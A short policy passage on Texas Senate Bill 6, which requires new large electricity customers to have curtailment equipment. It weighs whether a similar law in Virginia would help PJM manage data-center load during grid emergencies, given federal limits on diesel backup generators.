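Texas, which is outside PJM, has gone further by law. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets utilities cut them off during load shedding. In an emergency, the state's grid operator can also require large customers with substantial backup generation to run it or cut their use. The law is in force, though it left many details to state regulators.

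If Virginia had a law like this, a utility could remotely disconnect a new data center in a repeat of July 2, and PJM would depend less on a chain of phone calls and the customer's cooperation.

A law modeled on Texas's equipment rule would not cover northern Virginia's existing data centers. A state also could not waive federal limits on diesel engines, so PJM might still need an order under section 202(c) before many of the data centers' backup generators could run for long.
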